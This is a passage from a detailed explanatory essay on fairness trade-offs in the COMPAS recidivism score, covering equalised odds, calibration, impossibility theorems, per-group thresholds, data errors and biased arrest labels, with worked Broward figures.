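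In the table, "low risk" means below the single threshold, so it includes people who fall just short of it. The 7 percent is a relative increase in crimes by released defendants, not 7 additional crimes for every 100 people. The increase under equalised odds would be at least as large, because equalised odds also requires equal TPRs and so leaves fewer rules to choose from. It might be only slightly larger if the risk score ranked both groups about equally well.

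### Assumptions and replies

The result depends on which effects the calculation includes and how it weights them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues weight all violent crimes equally and all detentions equally, though they acknowledge that jailing the only carer of young children does more harm than jailing someone without children. They say that different weights would leave the mathematics largely unchanged but are hard to estimate. They also exclude long-term effects. If people wrongfully detained lose jobs or homes and become more likely to offend later, a rule that spreads wrongful detention more evenly could have benefits that the estimate leaves out.

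Another weakness is that the study uses violent arrests over two years to measure the benefit of pretrial detention, but most defendants would not spend two years in jail awaiting trial. Detention would prevent only the crimes they would have committed during that wait, so the number of additional crimes under equal FPRs would be smaller. The percentage could also change if high-risk people tend to reoffend sooner.

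Arrests may also misstate risk. If police watch black neighbourhoods more closely, a white defendant with the same arrest record as a black defendant may be more dangerous than the score suggests, which would weaken the case that a single threshold maximises safety. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept this concern but think it is weaker for violent crime than for minor offences. They cite research in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violence matched victims' reports. This is a reasonable defence of their own figures, but it gives less support to conclusions about the general COMPAS score, which also covers minor offences.

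The trade-off is also less rigid than it appears in the table, because the study fixes the detention rate at 30 percent. In the violent-crime sample that ProPublica analysed, 652 of 4,020 people, or 16 percent, had a new violent arrest. Even with perfect predictions, a rule that detains 30 percent of this group must detain many people who would not have committed a violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest raising the threshold for everyone, collecting better data, or replacing jail with community supervision. Each would reduce the harm from wrongful flags while keeping one threshold for all. A county could also combine any of these with separate thresholds.

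Some writers reject the single threshold on principle. *Reprogramming Fairness*, an article on criminal sentencing, proposes a framework based on equalised odds and modelled on affirmative action in American universities. On a view like this, some loss of predictive efficiency may be acceptable if errors are distributed more fairly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues would probably resist the comparison. They allow that a university may depart from a single threshold because it is choosing a whole class and may value its diversity, but they treat detention as a series of decisions about individuals. So the disagreement is partly about whether a court owes something to black defendants as a group or only owes each defendant the same standard. An estimate of additional crimes cannot settle that question, but it does show roughly what supporters of equalised odds are asking the public to accept.

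### Whether retraining would do better

Instead of adjusting a fixed score, a developer could train a new model with equal error rates as one of its goals. A well-known argument that this can be much more accurate comes from *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017), which constructs a case where an accurate rule with equalised odds exists but adjusting a finished prediction does no better than tossing a coin.

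In a version about reoffending, half of all defendants reoffend, and the developer knows each person's group and their answer to one question, both coded as 1 or 0. Group 1 contains 90 percent of the reoffenders and 10 percent of the non-reoffenders. In both groups, the answer is 1 for 80 percent of reoffenders and 20 percent of non-reoffenders. A person's chance of reoffending is as follows.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 0 |
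|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 97% | 69% |
| Group 0 | 31% | 3% |

A model trained to make the fewest mistakes flags everyone whose chance is above 50 percent. Here that is everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0, whatever their answer. The model is right 90 percent of the time, but its FPR and TPR are both 100 percent in group 1 and zero in group 0. An agency that receives only these labels can learn only each person's group from them, so to equalise the error rates it has to flag both groups with the same probability, and it will be right half the time. Flagging everyone who gave the answer 1 would be right 80 percent of the time, with an FPR of 20 percent and a TPR of 80 percent in both groups.

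The failure disappears if the agency receives the four percentages instead of the labels. It can then set the threshold at 80 percent for group 1 and 20 percent for group 0, which flags exactly the people who gave the answer 1. Adjusting the thresholds therefore produces the best fair rule without retraining. This agrees with Hardt and colleagues' result that adjustment is optimal when the score is the best possible estimate of risk.

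Woodworth and colleagues give a second example, in which a detailed score does not solve the problem. Suppose the developer limits the model to a single input, perhaps to keep it simple. Training selects group, because group predicts slightly better than the answer. The score then takes only two values, and no choice of thresholds can recover the information in the unused answer. They conclude that developers should take account of equal error rates during training. Their own procedure does this, then also makes an adjustment after training, using a separate part of the data. They also show that finding the best fair classifier can be computationally intractable in general, and propose a weaker condition that makes training feasible for simple models.

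Cruz and Hardt found no sign of this problem in real data. Their main experiments used five prediction tasks from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, such as income, employment and health insurance, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records. For each task they trained 1,000 models using 20 combinations of methods. Some methods altered the training data to reduce disparities, and others built a fairness requirement into the training. On new data, none of them beat adjusting the most accurate model's thresholds by group.

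Many earlier papers had reported improvements over simple adjustment, which Cruz and Hardt attribute to two flaws in the comparisons. First, researchers often compared an adjusted rule with exactly equal error rates against a retrained model that still had a gap, which gave the retrained model an easier task. Second, the two methods often started from different underlying models, so a new method could seem to offer a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy merely because its risk estimates were better. To remove this advantage, Cruz and Hardt chose new thresholds for each fairness-trained model based on accuracy alone, a step they call *unprocessing*. This shows how good the underlying score is and let them compare models on equal terms.

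The two papers are compatible because they describe scores with different amounts of information. Woodworth and colleagues prove that adjustment can fail after a model has discarded useful information, either by reducing its estimates to labels or by leaving out an input. Cruz and Hardt used detailed scores from flexible models trained on very large datasets. They suggest that such scores are probably close to the best possible, which would explain why they did not encounter these failures. Their experiments cannot show that the same holds for a dataset of a few thousand defendants, or for a coarse commercial score.

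COMPAS falls somewhere between these cases. It does not use race as an input and ranks people about equally well within each group, unlike the model that looks only at group membership. The label-only rule for Broward fails in the same way as that model, though less severely, and loses 3.5 points of accuracy because it starts from labels. An adjustment that uses the deciles loses about one point, so retraining could recover little unless it also improved the score.

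A score can be somewhat more accurate than COMPAS. The logistic regression that Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained on Broward records ranked people by risk of violence slightly better than COMPAS did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 compared with 0.73, and adding race did not improve it. Jiang and Dobriban's network reached 68 percent accuracy for general reoffending, against 65 percent for COMPAS with the threshold at 5, although the samples differ and their network did use race. A gain of two or three points from a better score would be larger than the accuracy lost by equalising the error rates. A county could not retrain COMPAS, because the company owns the formula, but it could train a replacement on its own records and then set the thresholds by group.

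## What a high-risk label means once error rates are equal

Northpointe defended COMPAS on the ground that people flagged as high-risk reoffend at about the same rate whatever their race. Equalising error rates with separate thresholds makes those reoffending rates differ by race. A different choice of thresholds would not avoid this conflict, because it follows from arithmetic. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) sets out that arithmetic using the same Broward data.

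### How error rates determine what a flag means

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of these, N × p reoffend, and the rule flags a share of them equal to the TPR. The other N × (1 − p) do not reoffend, and the rule flags a share of them equal to the FPR. The share of flagged people who reoffend, which statisticians call the positive predictive value or PPV, is therefore

PPV = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR].

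Chouldechova rearranges this to put the FPR on its own:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, the first factor differs between them and the second does not, so the FPR and TPR cannot both be equal. The relation is easier to use as a statement about odds:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR.

The left side is the odds that a flagged person reoffends. The first factor on the right is the odds for anyone in the group, which are 1.06 for black defendants (1,901 to 1,795) and 0.65 for white defendants (966 to 1,488). The second factor is how much a flag multiplies those odds. With the cut at 5, this multiplier is 1.6 for black defendants and 2.2 for white defendants, which nearly makes up for the lower base rate among white defendants. Equalised odds requires the same multiplier for both groups. At the common point of (0.34, 0.63) it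 is about 1.85, so the odds for flagged people differ between the groups by the same ratio as the odds for everyone.

The same reasoning applies to unflagged people, with 1 − TPR and 1 − FPR in place of the two rates. The next table gives the share of people with each label who reoffended. The adjusted rule flags black defendants who scored 6 or higher, white defendants who scored 5 or higher, and 92 percent of white defendants who scored 4.

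| | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, common cut at 5 | 63.0% | 59.1% | 3.8 points |
| Flagged, adjusted rule | 65.9% | 54.6% | 11.4 points |
| Not flagged, common cut at 5 | 35.0% | 28.8% | 6.1 points |
| Not flagged, adjusted rule | 37.5% | 26.7% | 10.8 points |

Even before the adjustment, the labels did not mean exactly the same thing for both groups, especially the low-risk label. But the adjustment triples the difference among people labelled high-risk and nearly doubles it among those labelled low-risk.

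Equalising the error rates at a different point would not help much. At any such point, the odds of reoffending among flagged black defendants are 1.63 times those among flagged white defendants, because that is the ratio of the two groups' base odds. With the stricter cuts, 7 for black defendants and 5 for white defendants, roughly 69 percent of flagged black defendants and 59 percent of flagged white defendants reoffend. Randomising the finished labels gives 63 and 51 percent. This method removes flags from black defendants at random, which does not change the reoffending rate among those still flagged, but it also gives flags to white defendants at random, which lowers the rate among flagged white defendants to barely more than half.

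A more accurate score would narrow the difference between the groups, but slowly. Even with a false positive rate of 10 percent and a true positive rate of 90 percent, far better than COMPAS achieves, 91 percent of flagged people in one group would reoffend, compared with 85 percent in the other.

### The people whose labels change

The high-risk label loses meaning because, near the thresholds, the rule shifts it from riskier defendants to less risky ones. Of the black defendants who scored 5 and lose the label, 48 percent reoffended, compared with 40 percent of the white defendants who scored 4, most of whom gain it.

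These shares are estimates. Some of the counts behind them come from rounded error rates, which could shift a share by a fraction of a percentage point. Chance adds more uncertainty than rounding because the sets are small. The shares differ by about 8.5 points, with a margin of error of nearly 8 points either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from close to zero to 16 points. A score that ranks people with some success would produce a difference in this direction, since the black defendants scored a decile higher.

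*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) argues for calibration on the grounds that decision-makers have a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently if that score corresponds to different risks in different groups. A judge who knew that the high-risk flag had this problem might discount white defendants' flags and take black defendants' flags more seriously, which would partly undo the adjustment.

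The deciles do not change, and they keep roughly the same meaning for both groups. A county could preserve this information by showing judges the decile next to the adjusted flag, but judges who relied on the decile and applied one standard to everyone would bring back the original gap in error rates.

### Why no score can meet both standards

Chouldechova's identity concerns a flag. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores that take many values. They treat a score as a probability and ask for three things:

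- *Calibration within groups*: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.4, 40 percent reoffend.
- *Balance for the negative class*: non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

The last two conditions extend equal false positive and true positive rates to scores. Under the theorem, a score can meet all three conditions only if the available information allows perfect prediction or the groups have the same base rate.

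The proof is short. Let x be the average score of non-reoffenders and y the average score of reoffenders. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend, so the group's average score equals its base rate:

(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives 1 − y = x(1 − p)/p.

For black defendants in Broward, (1 − p)/p is 0.94, and for white defendants it is 1.54. Balance requires the same x and y in both groups, so both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, meaning every non-reoffender scores 0 and every reoffender scores 1. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, and a score can always meet the three conditions, if only by giving everyone the same number.

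The theorem applies to scores produced by people or software, and to rules that use a lottery. In its approximate version, a score that nearly meets all three conditions must either predict almost perfectly or be applied to groups with nearly equal base rates. COMPAS in Broward is not close to either case, since its accuracy is 65 percent and the base rates differ by 12 percentage points.

A simple flag can also have equal error rates and equal PPV in both groups if it never flags a non-reoffender. The FPR is then zero and the PPV is 100 percent in both groups, and the TPRs can be equal at any level. A risk score could hardly achieve this, because some people with the highest scores don't reoffend.

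McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, reaches the same impossibility by comparing how often each group receives a flag. Under equalised odds,

difference in flagging rates = (TPR − FPR) × difference in base rates.

At the common point, the groups' flagging rates differ by 0.29 × 12.1, or 3.5 percentage points, compared with 24 points under the cut at 5. The average calibrated score must differ between the groups by the full 12.1-point difference in base rates. Equalised odds allows that only if TPR − FPR is 1, which again means perfect prediction. Equalised odds also conflicts with demographic parity because, by the same formula, the flagging rates match only if the base rates match or the flag is no better than random. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak,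 2026) examines this conflict in detail.

### Keeping calibration and equalising one kind of error

Even when a calibrated score cannot have both error rates equal across groups, it may be able to have one of them equal. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), worked out when this is possible. They measure false positives by the average score of non-reoffenders, and false negatives by 1 minus the average score of reoffenders. An agency may equalise either measure, or a weighted sum of the two.

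The method leaves the group with the higher cost alone and makes predictions worse for the other group. With probability α, it replaces a person's score with the base rate of their group, so that the agency learns nothing about that person beyond their group. The scores stay calibrated, because people who receive the base rate as their score reoffend, on average, at the base rate. The required probability is

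α = (higher cost − lower cost) / (cost if everyone in the second group received its base rate − lower cost).

Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated score can equalise the chosen cost with fewer errors than their method, unless the agency starts from better scores. They are still dissatisfied with the method because it helps nobody in the group with the higher cost and withholds information about people picked at random. They expect most practitioners to find withholding this information objectionable in a criminal court.

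The method doesn't work on COMPAS. Pleiss and colleagues tried to equalise the false positive measure for black and white defendants and found that white defendants would need a score worse than no information. They show this only in a graph, without figures, but ProPublica's counts allow a rough check. Suppose each person's score is the reoffending rate for their label and group, as in the table above. Black non-reoffenders then have an average score of 47.5 percent and white non-reoffenders 35.9 percent. Giving every white defendant the base rate for white defendants would raise the white average only to 39.4 percent. The formula gives an α of about 3.4, but α is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

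Equalising false-negative rates fails too. On average, white reoffenders score 0.55 below 1 and black reoffenders score 0.45 below. Withholding all information about black defendants would raise their figure only to 0.49. It can't reach 0.55 because COMPAS is too weak a predictor and the base rates are too far apart.

The method did work on two other datasets. For income prediction, it equalised false negatives for men and women, but the difference in false positives grew. For heart disease prediction, it equalised a weighted sum of the errors for middle-aged and older adults with little change to the scores, because the two groups' sums were already close. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that an agency may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened form of both.

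Chouldechova considers an easier target, in which only the flag has to mean the same thing for both groups. If flagged black defendants reoffended at the white rate of 59.1 percent and the FPRs were equal, the rule would have to miss about 70 percent of black reoffenders, compared with 28 percent under the cut at 5. She considers this a substantial loss of accuracy, and warns that removing the disparity among non-reoffenders in this way may increase it among reoffenders. She suggests that, at least in some cases, it may be better to let the PPVs differ and equalise both error rates, which an agency can do with a separate cut for each group.

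### Approximate compromises

The theorems rule out meeting both standards exactly, and the approximate version says that the two cannot both be nearly met in a place like Broward. A county could still decide how much of each to give up. Moving only the cut for black defendants gives a middle option:

| Cuts (black, white) | Equalised odds gap | Difference in reoffending, flagged | Difference in reoffending, not flagged |
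|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 21.4 points | 3.8 points | 6.1 points |
| 6 and 5 | 10.9 points | 6.8 points | 8.7 points |
| 6 and 4 | 1.2 points | 11.7 points | 11.1 points |

The thresholds in the middle row halve the gap in error rates but add 3 points to the difference between the groups in the share of flagged defendants who reoffend. They label 4,016 people correctly, 13 more than a single cut at 5 for both groups. For a county that gives weight to both standards, they look better than either extreme, and they need no lottery. A strict supporter of equalised odds would object that the false positive rate is still 34 percent for black defendants and 23 percent for white defendants.

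Searching over more complicated rules has not produced a much better trade-off. Jiang and Dobriban tried to impose approximate forms of both standards and of demographic parity, but accuracy fell by 7 points and the low-risk label still did not mean the same thing in both groups.

Benger and Ligett also search the rules that meet their strict version of predictive parity for the one that deviates least from equalised odds. In a test that compared white defendants with everyone else, the same rule was both the closest to equalised odds and the most accurate of those that met the requirement. It labelled white defendants high-risk at scores of 7 or above and the others at 6 or above. It was correct for 67.7 percent of defendants, against 68.1 percent for the most accurate rule without any fairness condition, so meeting Northpointe's standard barely reduced accuracy in this test.

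### Changing the assumptions

Canetti and colleagues look for a way around the theorems by passing some cases to another decision-maker, such as a judge. They choose the share to pass on for each group and score so that the remaining people in both groups have the same distribution of scores. If the scores are calibrated, the remaining people in both groups also have the same base rate, which is one of Kleinberg and colleagues' exceptions. Applying any single threshold to them then gives equal error rates, and each label means the same thing in both groups.

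In a test on 5,278 defendants from Broward, the rule sent about 36 percent of all cases to a judge when it deferred only on black defendants, and about 25 percent when it deferred only on white defendants or on equal shares of both groups. Many of the deferred cases had very high or very low scores, which are the software's most confident predictions, so the judge would not receive only the hard cases. The equality also covers only the cases that the rule decides. Once the judge has decided the rest, the theorems apply again to the process as a whole. A defendant may also have to wait in jail for the extra hearing.

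A different approach treats base rates as something policy can change. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, assume that people's behaviour depends partly on how they expect a system to classify them and on the consequences. Their procedure first equalises error rates by randomised post-processing, much as Hardt and colleagues do. It then adjusts the consequences of a flag separately for each group until both groups comply with the law at the same rate. Once base rates and error rates are equal, a flag implies the same probability of reoffending in both groups.

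The drawback is that two people with the same flag may face different penalties because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty acknowledge this and do not recommend it. They also find that equal penalties are compatible with the other goals in a broad set of circumstances, though not in general.

The model fits COMPAS poorly. COMPAS scores a defendant before the two years in which he may reoffend, largely on a record he can no longer change, so the prospect of a flag gives him little reason to behave differently. If the model did apply, equalising behaviour in Broward would probably mean harsher consequences for flagged black defendants or milder ones for flagged white defendants, which few of ProPublica's readers would have considered a remedy.

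Penn and Patty also describe a 2021 result by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar in which the score stays calibrated and only the decisions based on it have equal error rates. Separate thresholds do something close to this with COMPAS. The approach avoids the impossibility theorems because it doesn't require a high-risk label to mean the same thing in both groups.

### Different risks or an unfair burden

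Defenders of COMPAS go further and argue from the arithmetic that unequal error rates are no evidence of bias, because treating equal risks equally can produce them.

Suppose, for example, that everyone has a risk of reoffending of either 30 or 60 percent, and a rule flags those at 60 percent. In one group of 1,000 people, half are at each level. In a second group of the same size, 800 are at 30 percent and 200 are at 60 percent. The rule treats people with the same risk alike, and 60 percent of flagged people reoffend in both groups. Yet the FPR is 36 percent in the first group (200 of 550) and 12.5 percent in the second (80 of 640), and the TPRs are 67 and 33 percent. The error rates differ because the first group has more people at the higher risk level, including more who do not reoffend.

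McNamara found the same pattern with a model that did not use Northpointe's formula. He trained a logistic regression on ProPublica's data to predict reoffending from facts such as age, gender and criminal history. On new cases, its average prediction was close to the true rate both for black defendants and for everyone else. But among people who did not reoffend, the average predicted risk was 47.8 percent for black defendants and 36.2 percent for others. Among those who did reoffend, the averages were 61.5 and 47.4 percent. We should therefore expect a gap like the one ProPublica reported from any reasonably calibrated score in this county.

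The argument still depends on rearrest being an equally good measure of reoffending in both groups. Chouldechova points out that police cleared only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in the United States in 2015, so some people counted as non-reoffenders probably did reoffend.

She also compared black and white non-reoffenders directly. The odds of a score of 5 or more were 2.6 times as high for black non-reoffenders, and still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, gender, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge. Other answers on the questionnaire could explain the remaining difference, as they could in ProPublica's similar regression, so the comparison does not refute the argument from different risks.

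Critics of COMPAS can accept all the arithmetic and still object to the outcome. As Kleinberg and colleagues put it, non-reoffenders in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant their higher scores. McNamara describes the same people as atypical members of their group who are penalised for the behaviour of others, because the software predicts their future from the records of people who resemble them.

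Chouldechova shows how to measure that burden. If a flag raises a penalty from a minimum to a maximum, the average difference in penalty between black and white non-reoffenders is

(maximum − minimum) × (FPR for black defendants − FPR for white defendants).

If a high-risk flag added 30 days in jail, then with the cut at 5 it would add an average of 6.4 more days for black non-reoffenders than for white non-reoffenders. A simulation based on Pennsylvania's sentencing guidelines produced longer average sentences for black defendants among both reoffenders and non-reoffenders, except for the most serious charges, where there were too few cases to tell. The pattern was the same when the sentence rose gradually with the decile. The size of this burden does not depend on whether the formula is biased, but it is a burden only if the flag is bad for the person who receives it. In a programme that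 offers flagged people treatment or housing, the group with more flags would receive more help.

However, nobody can identify the non-reoffenders when the decision is made. A judge at a bail hearing sees people with different estimated risks, and under the adjusted rule a white defendant with a 40 percent risk is usually flagged while a black defendant with a 48 percent risk is not. Pointing to differences in risk is a good answer to the charge that COMPAS scores the same risk differently by race. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about whom its mistakes harm, because a person wrongly held in jail loses the same 30 days whatever caused the error.

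## Checking that the gap stays closed

The adjusted rule brings the error rates of black and white defendants in Broward to within 0.3 percentage points of each other, but its thresholds were chosen using the records of these same defendants. The gap could reopen when a county applies the rule to later defendants, because the original sample was small, the records contain mistakes, or policing or the score itself changes. There may also be a gap that doesn't show up in the figures, if rearrest is a worse measure of reoffending for one group than for the other.

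### Chance in small samples

An error rate measured on n people has a standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, of

√(rate × (1 − rate) / n).

For an FPR, n is the number of non-reoffenders in the group, and for a TPR it is the number of reoffenders. The next table uses an FPR of 34 percent and a TPR of 63 percent. The row for white women assumes a group of 500, of whom 36 percent reoffended, as women did in ProPublica's data overall. (With 2,454 white defendants and 1,395 women among 7,214 people, we would expect about 475 white women if race and sex were unrelated.)

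| Group | Non-reoffenders | Reoffenders | Standard error of FPR | Standard error of TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1,795 | 1,901 | 1.1 points | 1.1 points |
| White defendants | 1,488 | 966 | 1.2 points | 1.6 points |
| White women (assumed) | 320 | 180 | 2.6 points | 3.6 points |

Small and colleagues report gaps of about 0.0001, or a hundredth of a percentage point. To measure white women's TPR that precisely, a researcher would have to follow about 23 million white women who reoffended.

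Some gap is likely to reappear by chance, because thresholds that fit one sample perfectly are slightly wrong for the wider population, and the next sample differs from that population too. If nothing else changed and the next group of defendants were as large as ProPublica's, the black and white FPRs would typically differ by 2.3 points and the TPRs by 2.7. The equalised odds gap would average nearly 3 points. A difference above about 5 points in either rate would be hard to explain by chance and is a reasonable sign that the rule has failed. For white women, chance alone would typically produce a TPR difference of 5 points or more, so a county would need several years of data to check a rule for four groups.

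Researchers can imitate this test by setting some records aside. Jiang and Dobriban did so 50 times with their own risk score, each time fitting the rules on about 1,850 defendants and testing them on as many others. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the gap, in points, over the 50 repetitions. Each rule had a limit of 5 points for the differences it was meant to control.

| Rule | TPR gap, fitting data | TPR gap, new data | FPR gap, fitting data | FPR gap, new data |
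|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for equalised odds | 9 ± 0 | 9 ± 4 | 3 ± 0 | 4 ± 3 |
| Thresholds for demographic parity | 4 ± 0 | 4 ± 3 | 3 ± 0 | 3 ± 3 |
| Their own method, four requirements | 3 ± 2 | 3 ± 2 | 5 ± 1 | 5 ± 3 |
| An earlier method by Celis and colleagues, four requirements | 5 ± 15 | 5 ± 16 | 4 ± 18 | 4 ± 18 |

The averages hardly change on new data, which is encouraging, but the spread for the thresholds rises from almost nothing to 3 or 4 points, about what the formula above predicts for samples of this size. A county gets only one draw, so the spread matters to it as much as the average. In the last row, an average gap of 5 with a spread of 16 means that most repetitions had almost no gap and a few had a very large one, so the average alone is misleading. The method was right only half the time, so it probably flagged nearly everyone or nearly no one in most repetitions.

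Jiang and Dobriban count a limit as met if the average gap is within two standard deviations of it, so a TPR gap of 9 ± 4 meets a limit of 5. This test is lenient because a noisier rule passes more easily.

An adjustment can widen a gap that was small to begin with. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, adjusted predictions of drug use for men and women, using survey data on 1,885 people. They fitted the adjustment on a third of the data and tested it on another third. On average over 200 runs, the error rates of men and women who had not used cannabis in the past decade differed by 5.2 points before the adjustment and by more afterwards. They attribute the increase to the small samples, each with only about 200 such people. In Broward, the gap between black and white defendants is large enough to justify an adjustment,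 but the 0.3-point difference between the FPRs of men and women is not.

### Mistakes in the records

More data would not help if the records are wrong, and ProPublica's contain a serious mistake. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting the number of defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment. ProPublica collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 had a full two years in which to reoffend. Those defendants should have been excluded, but the plot included people assessed as late as the end of 2014.

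ProPublica kept people in the data if it could observe them for two years *or* if they reoffended within two years. Among those assessed after the cut-off date, this removed everyone who had not reoffended and kept 998 people who had. The data therefore contain 44 percent more reoffenders than they should, and the base rate of reoffending for all defendants is 45.1 percent instead of 36.2 percent. Barenstein's corrected counts give the following figures.

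| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 3,139 | 2,454 | 2,132 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| TPR | 72.0% | 72.1% | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63.0% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 48.6% |

The FPRs stay the same because the mistake added only reoffenders. The TPRs barely change because the extra reoffenders had similar scores to the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, as does the case for different thresholds. Barenstein also found that the ROC curve for all defendants combined was essentially unchanged, which suggests that error rates at other thresholds change little too.

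If they do, the correction still changes which thresholds are best. With the original base rates and equal weight on both errors, a common point near the black cut of 6 had slightly fewer errors than one near the black cut of 7 (0.357 against 0.359). With the corrected base rates, the cut of 7 is clearly better, at 0.338 against 0.354, because non-reoffenders make up a larger share of defendants and so the FPR counts for more. Together with the matching cut of 5 for white defendants, it would label about 66.5 percent of people correctly, compared with 65.0 percent for a single cut at 5. On the corrected data, then, a county could nearly close the gap and also gain accuracy.

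The correction makes COMPAS look weaker. Flagging nobody would be right for 62.3 percent of black and white defendants together, less than 3 percentage points below the single threshold of 5, compared with almost 12 points below it in the original data. For white defendants alone, flagging nobody is slightly more accurate than that threshold. The meaning of a flag also differs slightly more between the two groups. Whenever the error rates are equal, the odds of reoffending are 1.73 times as high for flagged black defendants as for flagged white defendants, up from 1.63 in the original data.

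Wrong matches between scores and criminal records are a smaller problem. ProPublica estimated that 3.75 percent of its matches were wrong, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Suppose each wrong match gives a person the outcome of a random member of the same group. With the cut at 5, the true FPRs would then be about half a point lower than the measured ones in both groups, and the gap would hardly change. If wrong matches were twice as common in one group, its FPR would be off by about a point. That error wouldn't change ProPublica's finding, but it is larger than the gap that remains under the adjusted rule.

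Other defects are harder to measure. Barenstein notes that ProPublica dropped the last 756 people on its list without explanation, and another 670 because it could not find their case records. Someone who moved away and reoffended in another state may also appear as a non-reoffender.

The scores may also contain errors. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, found many Broward defendants with long criminal histories and low scores. They suspect data entry mistakes but cannot confirm this because the formula is secret. The thresholds partly allow for such mistakes because they were fitted to the scores as recorded. If a county later improved its data entry, it would have to refit the thresholds.

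If the error rates change when someone else rebuilds the sample from the raw records, that is a sign of failure at this stage. Barenstein found the mistake in ProPublica's data with a plot that took little work. Northpointe had missed it when analysing the same data for its reply to ProPublica.

### When rearrest hides reoffending

Even perfect arrest records would not tell a county who committed a new offence, so equal measured error rates can hide unequal true ones.

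Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, police rearrest 400 people, and the rule flags 240 of them. It also flags 180 of the other 600. The measured TPR is 60 percent and the measured FPR is 30 percent in both groups, so the rule appears to satisfy equalised odds. But if police caught every reoffender in the first group and missed 100 in the second, the second group's true rates depend on how many of those 100 the rule flagged.

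| Uncaught reoffenders flagged | True FPR, second group | True TPR, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 36% | 48% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 54% |
| 60 of 100 | 24% | 60% |
| 100 of 100 | 16% | 68% |

No row matches the first group on both rates. If being caught is a matter of luck, the third row is the most likely, because the rule would then flag uncaught reoffenders as often as caught ones. Innocent people would face an FPR of 30 percent in the heavily policed group and 24 percent in the other, and the arrest records would not reveal this difference.

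Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, turned this reasoning into a test. An analyst assumes a number of uncaught reoffenders, and their formulas give the lowest and highest possible true error rates, whoever those people are. They applied it to COMPAS, assuming that police caught every black reoffender but that another 12 percent of white defendants reoffended without being caught, which would make the true reoffending rates about equal. The gap in error rates grew in most of the possible cases, although one might expect it to disappear if it came from different base rates, as critics of ProPublica often argue. Applied to ProPublica's counts, the formulas give an equalised odds gap of at least 24 points, up from the measured 21.4.

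If the same assumption held, the adjusted rule would leave a true FPR gap of between 3.5 and 16.5 points. If the rule flagged caught and uncaught reoffenders equally often, the true FPR would be about 34 percent for black defendants and 27 percent for white defendants. The assumption about uncaught reoffenders is extreme, since police would have to miss almost a quarter of white reoffenders and no black ones. If only 3 percent of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, the FPRs would differ by less than 2 points.

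The evidence on who gets caught varies by crime. For drug offences, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as black Americans to use or sell drugs, although black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. A rule that equalises error rates for drug arrests would therefore probably still be harsher on black defendants who do not offend.

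For violent crime, arrest data may undercount offences by black people more than offences by white people. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Police arrested white offenders at higher rates than black offenders for assault and robbery, and at similar rates for rape and murder. Most of the difference arose because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were black. The study suggests that police may put less effort into crimes with black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate.

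This study doesn't settle the matter for Broward. Florida was not among the 16 states, and the data cover only crimes known to police that involved one offender and one victim. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of the crime, even the direction of the racial difference depended on which crimes they included. The general COMPAS score also covers both violent and minor offences, so the two biases might partly cancel out.

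No amount of arrest data can show that a rule has failed in this way. A county can only calculate how much uncaught reoffending would reopen the gap, then compare that amount with outside evidence such as victim surveys. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which repeats the COMPAS analysis, warns that such calculations can give false reassurance when their assumptions are unrealistic.

### When the recorded group is wrong

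An adjustment by race also depends on the county recording race correctly. ProPublica used the sheriff's classification, and agencies do not all classify people alike. In the national data on violent crime, police recorded almost every Hispanic victim as white. ProPublica counted Hispanic defendants separately, so a county that recorded them as white would fit its "white" threshold to a different group of people.

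Awasthi and colleagues studied what happens when some group labels are wrong in the records used to fit the label-only rule, but correct when the agency applies it. They prove that neither error-rate difference can grow as long as two conditions hold:

- Among people with the same true group and outcome, mistakes in the recorded group are unrelated to whether the original rule flagged the person.
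- For each outcome, the shares of people with the wrong label in the two groups add up to no more than 100 percent, and neither share is 100 percent.

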